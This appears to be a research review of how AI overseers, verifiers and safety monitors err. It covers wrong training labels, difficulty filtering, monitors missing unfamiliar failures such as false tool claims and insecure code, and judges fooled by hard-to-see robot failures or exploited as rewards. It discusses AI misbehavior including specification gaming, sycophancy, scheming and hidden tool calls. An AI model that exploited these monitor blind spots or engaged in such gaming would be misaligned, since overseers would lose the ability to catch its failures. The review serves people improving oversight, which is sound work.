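Suppose an overseer calls sound outputs "sound" 95% of the time. If one of these outputs is mislabeled "faulty", the overseer's pass rate on it is 0.05, and there is a 66% chance that eight rollouts all fail. The pass rate is also 0.05 on a correctly labeled faulty output whose fault the overseer cannot detect, because the overseer calls that output "sound" 95% of the time too. The two items have the same label and the same pattern of verdicts, so no number of extra rollouts could tell them apart.

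Extra rollouts were more useful for coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at tasks it had never solved. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79.2% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 34.4% of those it then solved. A coding agent rarely passes an unreasonable test by chance, but an overseer that occasionally answers "faulty" will sometimes match a wrong label.

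The number of never-solved items with wrong labels depends on the overall label error rate. In the earlier worked example, 200 of the 10,000 items were subtle faults that the overseer caught 1% of the time. If label errors fell at random across that pool, eight rollouts per item would give the following average numbers of never-solved items.

| Wrong labels in the pool | Never solved, wrong label | Never solved, subtle fault with correct label | Share with wrong labels |
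|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68 | 181 | 27% |
| 5% | 170 | 175 | 49% |
| 20% | 680 | 148 | 82% |

(The shares also count about three common faults with correct labels.)

At a label error rate of 20%, most of the never-solved items a developer dropped would have bad labels, as in SWE-Gym, but at 2%, most would be real faults that the overseer needs to learn. Pass rates are similar in both cases, so the developer has to estimate the error rate another way.

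Some wrong labels give items a pass rate near 1. If a labeller misses a subtle fault and records the output as sound, an overseer that also misses it will match the label almost every time, and the filter will drop the item as mastered. This is probably common, since a fault that is hard for an overseer to see may also be hard for a labeller. It also makes the subtle faults that were caught and correctly labelled more valuable.

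Distinguishing rare failures from faulty labels matters most in supervised training, where never-solved items give the strongest signal. Training on these items improves the model most if their labels are correct and damages it most if they are wrong.

### How often overseers' labels are wrong

The best-known figure for faulty labels concerns PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released for training overseers to check mathematical solutions step by step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, which would be around 160,000 of the roughly 800,000 labels used in training.

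The 20% figure comes, by way of an earlier paper, from a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. The discussion is titled "Question about the correctness of step-level rating" and appears in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*. A comment is weaker evidence than an audit with a published method, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

The labelling procedure makes a substantial error rate plausible. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the dataset, labellers could join the main phase only if they agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept checking the labellers' work and removed those whose quality slipped too far. The 75% threshold was a minimum for admission, so it does not give the error rate of the finished dataset.

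The researchers also deliberately chose difficult material by selecting, in each round, the solutions with wrong final answers that their current overseer had rated most highly. These convincing mistakes are the most useful for training an overseer, but people may also find them harder to label. If so, wrong labels and subtle faults would be concentrated in the same part of the data.

Many developers estimate step labels instead, by having a model complete the solution several times from each step, as Xiong and colleagues did for their judge. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes how this method can label a correct step "wrong" if every completion happens to fail, or a wrong step "correct" if the model later corrects the mistake. Correct steps labelled "wrong" should be most common on hard problems, where the model seldom reaches a correct answer even from a correct step.

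*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that these labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions. More data did not solve the problem in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which collected about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions to each and eight completions from every step. Overseers trained on the resulting labels were still much worse at finding the wrong step than one trained on human labels.

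Automatic checkers also make more mistakes on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a developer used its verdicts as labels, many hard problems would be recorded as never solved even if the model being trained had answered them correctly.

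### Telling a wrong label from a missed fault

In many cases, running the code can show whether the label is correct. For the faulty summing function described earlier, a checker can ask for the sum of the first three numbers in the list 1, 2, 3. The function returns 3 instead of 6, so the label "faulty" is correct, and the item should stay in the data even if the overseer has never judged it correctly. If the label came from a failed test, the checker can also write a correct version of the function and see whether the test rejects that too.

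Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that an output is sound. Zhang and colleagues left 37% of the passing patches undetermined because those patches had neither a confirmed counterexample nor a rating of correct from both models. A developer could likewise set undetermined items aside for closer review.

An audit like this is affordable if it covers only never-solved items. The language models in the SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the agent runs. In the worked example with 5% wrong labels, the filter would drop about 350 never-solved items, and checking them at that price would cost roughly $450. A cheaper first pass might handle many of them, because ratings made without running any code matched the audit's final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT.

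For outputs that can't be run as code, such as essays or summaries, the developer needs a more capable model or a person to check the label. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. A method that corrects training for a known rate of label errors failed when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

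A stronger model can have the same blind spots as the overseer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If a stronger model agrees with the overseer against the label, both may have missed the fault. R3's data filtering removed every item on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but we can't tell how many from the disagreement alone. A stronger model's verdict is more convincing when the model agrees with the label and identifies a specific fault that someone can confirm.

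Dropping every item on which a model and a label disagree can also change the mix of training data. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied a filter that kept an overseer's written reasoning only if its verdicts matched the labels. Matches were harder to get for longer solutions, so the filter changed the distribution of solution lengths. The researchers link this shift to worse performance outside mathematics among overseers that write out their reasoning. Keeping every doubtful item also has risks, since classifiers that give a score directly were highly sensitive to wrong labels in the same study.

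Some labels depend on a rule that the item does not state. For example, Anthropic's classifier had to judge whether a user had authorised a dangerous command. Running the command again would not settle this, and two careful labellers might disagree. The SWE-Gym repairs suggest that the developers could decide what counts as permission and add that rule to the overseer's instructions before measuring its pass rate again.

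## What do detectors miss when a failure type is scarce or absent in training?

Detectors often miss most failures of a type that was absent from their training, even when they catch about 90% of familiar failures. In the most extreme case, a safety classifier trained without insecure code flagged 0.0% of 1,998 examples of it. However, some detectors missed more unfamiliar failures only because they required stronger evidence to flag anything, not because they had become worse at recognising such failures. None of these experiments filtered an overseer's training data by difficulty, and those on monitors left out whole failure types, which is more drastic than removing the hardest or easiest examples.

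### Lost skill or a stricter threshold

An overseer may miss more failures because it has become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or because it has raised its threshold for flagging. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, measures the two separately. Let H be the recall, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then

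sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter threshold. An overseer with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has a d′ of 2.56. If it raises its threshold until only 1% of sound outputs trigger an alarm, its recall drops to 59%, although its d′ is still 2.56.

These formulas assume that the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two normal distributions with equal variance, which may not hold for a real overseer. Even without that assumption, an overseer that misses more failures and also raises more false alarms has become worse at the task.

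### Training on misbehavior that is easy to construct

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 3,010 samples, which pair misbehavior with acceptable answers to the same tasks. The test has three categories. The first, safety and permission violations, includes harmful answers and insecure code, and the fault is usually visible in the output. The second, sycophancy and bias, covers cases where a model gives up a correct answer because the request hints at a wrong one. In the third, specification gaming, a model appears to complete a task while defeating its purpose, for example by hard-coding the expected test outputs.

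The first test used 22 existing models as monitors. They missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehavior, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Violations were the easiest category to detect, while sycophancy was often missed. Asking for quoted evidence cut GPT-4o-mini's miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 50%. Its d′ fell from 0.83 to 0.67, so the gain in recall came from a looser threshold.

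The training data of these 22 models is mostly unknown, so their errors can't be traced to missing examples. To study the effect of missing examples, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor on up to 153,581 samples of easily constructed misbehavior, along with acceptable answers. They treat specification gaming as a type of misbehavior the monitor had not seen in training.

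After training on insecure code alone, the model missed 0% of insecure code, down from 59%, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on the full dataset, it missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

The same experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B gave a similar pattern. Each cell below shows the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate, in percent.

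| Test | Before training | Trained on insecure code only | Trained on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 14.8 / 39.5 | 0.3 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 0.8 |
| Harmful answers | 16.7 / 39.8 | 34.2 / 26.0 | 12.8 / 12.2 |
| Sycophancy in answers | 59.6 / 4.9 | 71.1 / 9.3 | 19.4 / 9.6 |
| Sycophancy in reasoning | 52.8 / 8.3 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 9.7 |
| Gaming in code | 43.3 / 46.6 | 89.9 / 1.0 | 77.9 / 0.7 |
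| Gaming in answers | 37.2 / 12.8 | 55.7 / 0.2 | 42.0 / 0.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains from training do not reliably carry over to unfamiliar misbehavior. The miss rates support this, but the false alarm rates suggest that much of the problem is the threshold. Before training, the monitor flagged 56.7% of the gaming in code and 46.6% of the acceptable code, little better than guessing. After training on the full dataset, it flagged 22.1% of the gaming and only 0.7% of the acceptable code. The monitor became better at telling the two apart (d′ rose from 0.25 to 1.69), but it also became more reluctant to flag anything (its criterion rose from about 0 to 1.6).

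The same conclusion holds without assuming normal curves. If the trained monitor also flagged a random 46% of the code it had passed, its false alarm rate would return to 46.6% and its recall would be 58.1%, slightly above the 56.7% it had before training. Training on other failures therefore made the monitor flag code much less often without making it worse at recognising gaming in code. A developer could partly reverse the drop in flags by lowering the threshold.

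Sycophancy in answers is a clearer case of lost skill. After training on insecure code alone, the monitor missed 71.1% of it, up from 59.6%, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.9% to 9.3%, so a change of threshold could not explain the decline. The result on gaming in code is ambiguous because the same monitor had a higher d′ than before training but failed the random-flagging check, with a recall of 51.5%.

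Narrow training didn't always hurt. A Qwen3-8B monitor trained only on harmful answers became better at detecting gaming in answers, missing 35.1% with 1.9% false alarms. So a monitor can get better at detecting a failure type that is absent from its training, if the types it trains on are relevant. Yang and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

This experiment only loosely resembles difficulty filtering. The monitors learned by supervised training, and failure types were missing for reasons unrelated to how well the monitor recognised them. A difficulty filter would more often leave a few examples of each type.

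### Seven failure types held out of training

Commercial monitors are hard to test on new kinds of failure because their developers may already have trained them on something similar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, supplies about 85,000 conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe" for training guard models, which are classifiers that estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Seven test sets contain types of failure that the training set leaves out.

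They set each guard model's threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in training. Because every monitor has the same false alarm rate on such conversations, the recall figures are easier to compare than those in AutoMonitor-Bench. The table gives recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last column comes from a separate experiment whose training set also included the six other failure types.

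| Held-out failure | Guard model | With detectors of unfamiliar input | Trained on the six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Scheming in the written reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
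| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but less than a third of the failures in the seven held-out types. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 39% for the guard model and 45% with the detectors, but those averages include the familiar conversations.

The differences between types are more informative than the average. The guard model did best on controlling advice, which is harmful advice in an ordinary conversation and so resembles the unsafe training examples. A language model searched the training set for each held-out type and found the most matches for this one, at 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to the searching model's mistakes, but some overlap may have helped the guard model.

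At the other extreme, the guard model caught almost no false claims about tools, such as telling a user that a playlist exists after the command to create it has failed. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe". Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model learned to treat all tool calls as safe. If so, an overseer trained on only sound examples of some kind of output may do worse than one trained on no examples of it. A rule that drops only never-solved items could have this effect, because it removes the subtle faults and keeps the sound outputs that resemble them. A filter that also drops always-solved items would remove many of those sound outputs.

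MOOD and AutoMonitor-Bench take their insecure code from the same earlier dataset. Guard models that had seen no insecure code in training caught none of it, while a similarly sized monitor trained on it missed 0.3%, so the failure was not inherently hard to recognise. Even without monitor training, Qwen3-8B caught 85% of it when instructed to look for misbehavior, though with many false alarms. A general model may know about a fault from earlier training and still not use that knowledge after narrow training as a classifier.

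### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues tried to catch unfamiliar failures by adding detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data. One fine-tunes a language model on safe conversations and then measures how badly it predicts the words of a new one. The other records the guard model's internal activations on safe conversations and measures how far a new conversation lies from them, allowing for how much the activations normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). The combined score is

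S = S_guard + λ · S_unfamiliar

where λ is the largest weight that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing λ this way keeps the held-out failures out of the tuning.

The detectors raised average recall on the held-out types by about eight points, but mostly on types the guard model already caught fairly often. A false claim about a tool may differ from normal text in only a few words, and averaging over the whole conversation hides the difference.

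A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors. (Without the familiar conversations, the averages are 29.9% and 28.5%.) This lead is less impressive than it looks because much of it came from scheming, where the small model already did better than the large one without any detectors, at 35.8% to 24.8%. Neither model caught more than 1% of the tool deception or insecure code.

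The extra recall also came with false alarms on unfamiliar input that the 1% false alarm rate doesn't reflect. To test this, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's data cut this to 7.6% without lowering recall, so developers can correct such mistakes once they know about them.

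Loosening the guard model's own threshold had a similar effect on recall. When its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, its average recall, including the familiar conversations, rose from 38.8% to 44.1%.

Training on the six other failure types helped more than the detectors did, but the gains varied by failure type. Recall on scheming rose to between 69% and 82% in all six models that Feng and colleagues tried. For false claims about tools, nearly all of the gain in Gemma 2 9B came from training on a related type, hidden tool calls, which by itself raised recall from 0.6% to 28.4%. None of the other types closely resembled insecure code, and recall on it stayed below 2%.

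If a difficulty filter removes one type of subtle fault, the harm to detection may therefore depend on whether similar faults remain in the training data. An overseer that no longer trains on false reports about tools has some chance of noticing one if it still trains on hidden tool calls, but probably very little if the filter has removed both.

### Where the case for keeping hard examples comes from

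Some supervised learning experiments remove training examples by difficulty, which is closer to what a filter does. Two lines of work from 2020 raise opposing considerations. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman argued that many datasets have a long tail of many small subgroups that together make up a substantial share of the data. Some subgroups appear only once in the training set. A model cannot distinguish a mistake from the only sample of a real subgroup, but if the tail is long enough, memorising such examples will on average reduce errors on new data. By that argument, the odd examples that a filter might discard are the model's only source of information about some subgroups.

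*Dataset Cartography*, by Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues, gave a reason to favor examples of intermediate difficulty. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each example's label throughout training. Examples with a consistently high probability were "easy to learn", those with a consistently low one were "hard to learn", and those whose probability fluctuated were "ambiguous". Training on the ambiguous third improved performance on unfamiliar test data, while many hard-to-learn examples were mislabeled. This selection closely resembles a difficulty filter, since both keep items on which the model's results vary.

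Both arguments can be correct, because label errors and rare cases may lie among the same hard examples.

### What pruning does to small groups

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several ways of choosing a smaller training set from each of ten datasets that contain misleading patterns. In one dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. The important measure is therefore accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, which is often a rare combination such as a waterbird on land.

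One method ranks examples by how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels early in training, then keeps those nearest the middle of the ranking. The table compares this method with random selection on six of the ten datasets. Both kept 40% of the examples.

| Task | Worst group, random | Worst group, middle | Average, random | Average, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
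| Waterbirds and landbirds | 58.2% | 50.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| City and country cars | 44.8% | 26.4% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 77.4% | 63.9% | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| Relations between sentences | 60.5% | 61.8% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| Hair color | 58.9% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

Keeping only examples of intermediate difficulty reduced accuracy on the worst group in eight of the ten datasets, and in nine of ten when 60% of the examples remained. Average accuracy often barely changed. On the colored digits, the model got every image in its worst group wrong but still averaged 99% accuracy. On the toxic comments, the dataset closest to an overseer's task, accuracy on the worst group fell by 13.5 points.

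These results are weaker evidence against difficulty filters than they appear, because "middle" here means the middle of a ranking, not a pass rate near one half. If most examples are easy for a model, the middle of the ranking is easy too, and the rare groups are at the hard end. A filter that keeps examples with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would discard most of the easy majority in such a dataset and might keep many of the rare cases. Keeping the hardest 40% of examples raised worst-group accuracy on six of the ten datasets but lowered it on three, including toxic comments.

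How difficulty was measured also mattered. When Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked images or texts by how unusual they looked to a pretrained model and kept the middle 40%, results for the worst group were better than with random selection on five datasets and worse on five. A pass rate is more like the first measure, because both depend on whether the model being trained gets the item right.

When only a few percent of the training examples were kept, choosing the hardest ones often made the model perform very badly on its worst group, even if all groups were equally represented. Excluding the hardest 3% before choosing which examples to keep helped in several of these cases, probably because that 3% included examples that were mislabeled or too unusual for the model to learn much from.

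### When a filter removes an entire class

A pruning method called dynamic uncertainty is a closer match to a difficulty filter. It discards the examples for which the model's probability of the correct label fluctuates least during training. Like a zero-variance filter, it therefore tends to discard items that the model consistently gets right or wrong.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) applied this pruning method to CIFAR-100, a set of images of 100 kinds of object. With one of the networks tested, the method gave arguably the best average accuracy of those compared, but it failed badly on the worst class. By the time only 10% of the images remained, it had removed some classes completely. The worst affected classes were those that were hardest for the network before pruning.

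The original classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, so this happened because of difficulty alone. Rarity can make the problem worse by making examples harder to learn. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tested pruning on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer images than others. Pruning the most difficult images removed a disproportionate share of the rare classes and lowered performance. An overseer might likewise have a low pass rate on a rare failure mainly because it has seen few examples, and the filter would then remove some of those few.

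Mild pruning can be almost harmless. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), a model trained on a selected 80% of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, was very slightly less accurate on the hardest classes than one trained on all of it. Every ImageNet class has hundreds of images, so discarding a fifth of the data would rarely leave a class with too few. The same cut could leave too few examples of a failure type that starts with only 20.

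Vysogorets and colleagues found that setting a quota for each class worked better than ranking individual images. They measured the network's accuracy on each class, kept a larger share of the images from classes with more errors, and chose images at random within each class. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, but lowered average accuracy by just under six points.

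Some of that gain may come from a change of threshold. Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose measurements follow normal curves, one centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold for equally common classes gives error rates of 4.8% for the narrower class and 12.1% for the wider one. If the training set contains twice as many examples of the wider class, the threshold moves and both error rates become 9.1%. The curves overlap as much as before, so the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart.

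If the wider class consisted of faulty outputs, the overseer's miss rate would fall from 12.1% to 9.1%, but its false alarm rate would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. Readers of a study that reported only recall would mistake this change for an improvement in skill.

### How people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in searches of mammograms, luggage scans and road scenes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work showing that the effect persists in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

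These people had mostly kept their ability to recognise the target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of trials and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

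The size of the threshold shift is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign that journals may have favored striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift is much more certain, and an earlier meta-analysis also found that the threshold changes while sensitivity does not.

Telling people after each trial whether they were right made the shift about one standard deviation larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that an image contained no target, which may teach people to expect none. Without feedback, the shift can disappear or reverse. In some categorization experiments, people began to accept more doubtful cases as a category became rarer.

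Reinforcement learning also gives an overseer feedback after every verdict, and Xiong and colleagues' judge shifted in the same direction when most of the steps it was trained on were sound. The comparison applies only to training, because an overseer with fixed parameters does not adjust its threshold during use, even after a long run of sound outputs.

Practice with more frequent targets can move people's thresholds back. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one increased detection of rare targets. That remedy placed short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as a looser threshold would. Caruso and colleagues report that the looser threshold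 lasted into the blocks that followed.

Other remedies have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known answers (catch trials) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

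A difficulty filter can act like one of Wolfe's bursts if it removes mainly sound outputs, as in the earlier worked example. The looser threshold would help only with failures that the overseer can partly recognise. The people in Wolfe's experiments knew what their target looked like, whereas the guard models in MOOD had no examples of insecure code to learn from. Adding six other types of failure to the training set still left them missing about 98% of the insecure code.

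## Does a better watched model leave failures that are harder to detect?

A better watched model can leave failures that are harder to detect, even when fewer of them get past the overseer. In a robot experiment, training reduced undetected failures of one type from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, but the judge missed 50.0% of the failures that remained, compared with 31.1% without training. The experiment covers one narrow setting, though comparisons of weak and strong language models suggest the same. This matters for difficulty filters because developers measure pass rates on the watched model's past failures, and the model may now make different ones.

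### Absolute and conditional misses

Let b be the prevalence of a failure type, and c the overseer's miss rate on that type. Then

absolute misses = b × c

Absolute misses are undetected failures as a share of all outputs. Conditional misses are undetected failures as a share of all failures, or the miss rate, c. If the failure rate, b, falls faster than c rises, fewer failures go undetected even though the overseer catches a smaller share of them.

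The conditional miss rate can rise even if the overseer never changes, because the mix of easy and hard cases within a type of failure can shift. This differs from the previous section, where the guard models missed types of failure that their training had left out.

### The tray experiment

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured both kinds of miss while a simulated robot arm learned to put a cube in a tray. A scripted controller used settings such as where to move the cube, how far to lower it and whether to let go. In each round, the robot made 100 attempts with randomly drawn settings. The researchers then fitted a distribution to the settings from the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and drew the next round's settings from that distribution.

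The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that takes images and text as input. It was given one picture of the final scene, taken by a low camera in front of the tray, and judged whether the robot had completed the task. Its verdicts did not affect training, so the robot could not learn to fool it.

Guan and colleagues studied a failure called the "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the tray floor. They ran the experiment with 20 random seeds and compared the trained robot with an untrained one and with a control described below. The table gives averages over the seeds for rounds one to five.

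| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Absolute misses (accepted hovers per attempt) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Conditional misses (accepted hovers per hover) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

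Training made hovers about nine times rarer, but the judge's conditional miss rate, the share of hovers it missed, rose by a factor of 1.6. The absolute number of misses therefore fell by more than 80%. It fell with all 20 seeds, while the conditional miss rate rose with 14, fell with five and stayed the same with one.

### Why the remaining hovers were harder to see

The tray's rim is 20 mm above its floor. When the robot holds the cube above the rim, the camera has a clear view of the gap beneath it. When the cube is lower, the front wall can hide the gap and make the scene look much like a successful placement.

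Guan and colleagues tested this with a separate probe. In each of 40 scenes, they had the robot hold the cube in four positions above the rim and four below it. The judge accepted none of the 160 positions above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it.

Training removed a larger share of the high hovers than of the low ones. In 10,000 attempts, high hovers fell from 1,093 to 84, while low hovers fell from 499 to 91. This change in proportions explains nearly all of the rise in conditional misses. The judge accepted 86% of the untrained robot's low hovers and 6% of its high ones. Applying those rates to the trained robot's hovers gives a miss rate of 48%, close to the 49% in the pooled counts.

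The blind spot also depended on the camera angle. The judge accepted none of the 160 low hovers from directly above, 16 from the side, and all 160 from an oblique angle, where it also accepted 85 of the high hovers. Because the difficulty came partly from the angle, a second camera could have helped, while more training on pictures from the front might not have made much difference.

An earlier fixed test had missed the problem because it included hovers but not the kind the judge accepts. For this judge, task and camera, all the test's hovers were above the rim and the judge accepted none of them, so Guan and colleagues recorded no blind spot. In a later experiment that used the judge's verdicts to select training data, hovers made up 81% of the failures the judge accepted.

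### How much of the change came from learning?

More than half of the rise may have had little to do with the robot getting better. When Guan and colleagues refitted the settings to all the attempts as a control, whether or not they succeeded, success stayed at about 67% but conditional misses rose by 10.3 points. Selecting only the successes added another 8.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 15.8).

Refitting has this effect because it changes the shape of the distribution. The untrained robot chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the fitted distribution favors lower heights. Guan and colleagues calculate that one ideal refit raises the chance of a height setting below 20 mm from 35% to 41%.

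The controller's design probably contributed too. It capped the chance of letting go of the cube at 98%, and training reached that cap in every round, so a few hovers were bound to remain. The controller also used the same height settings whether or not it let go, so as it learned to release the cube close to the tray floor, its remaining hovers moved lower too. In a robot controlled by a neural network, hover height might not follow release height.

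The central result covers one judge, one task and one camera view, and only four to 15 hovers remained per seed after training. Guan and colleagues also revised the procedure after seeing earlier results. The experiment shows that absolute and conditional misses can move in opposite directions, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens elsewhere.

### Stronger language models make less obvious mistakes

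Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a larger difference between language models. They had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The judge and the stronger model here are both Qwen models and may miss the same errors, but the same trend appeared with nearly all the judges.

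By these figures, 32% of the weaker model's mistakes go undetected, compared with 83% of the stronger model's. The stronger model would therefore leave fewer undetected mistakes in total only if it made fewer than about 39% as many mistakes as the weaker one. In the tray experiment, failures fell by far more than this requires.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at several stages of training. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these rates understate how often a model in training finds verifier errors it can exploit, but say no one has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

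### When the overseer also supplies the reward

Undetected failures can become more common if the overseer's verdicts are used to train the watched model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores video frames of the robot's attempts. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

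Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that rate dropped to 54%, little better than guessing. Most failures in the test were attempts that made little progress, which Robometer recognised easily, so the weakness did not show in the overall figure.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied a system that generates images and judges them itself. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the system's verifier and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the verifier on labels it had produced raised the correlation only briefly, to a peak of 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth.

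### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge's blind spots can also change which questions a model answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. They varied the grader across 814 GRPO runs.

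Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so the models trained with them never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. The strictest judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, and they rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The table shows how many of these capitals the models had known before training but refused to give afterwards. None of the questions had appeared in training.

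| Grader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Model's own majority answer | 11% | 9% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 50% | 19% |
| Four strict judges, trained with separately | 89–98% | 53–82% |
| Majority of five strict judges | 95% | 85% |

The random rejections made the models abstain about as often as the strict judges did, so strictness explains only part of the loss. Combining judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers. The models retained the answers they withheld. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama model trained with one strict judge correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

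Only 12 of the 750 training questions caused this. Each asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama knew the answer. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on those 12. Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall abstention rate was 6% to 8% either way, so a developer who monitored only that rate would not have noticed the change.

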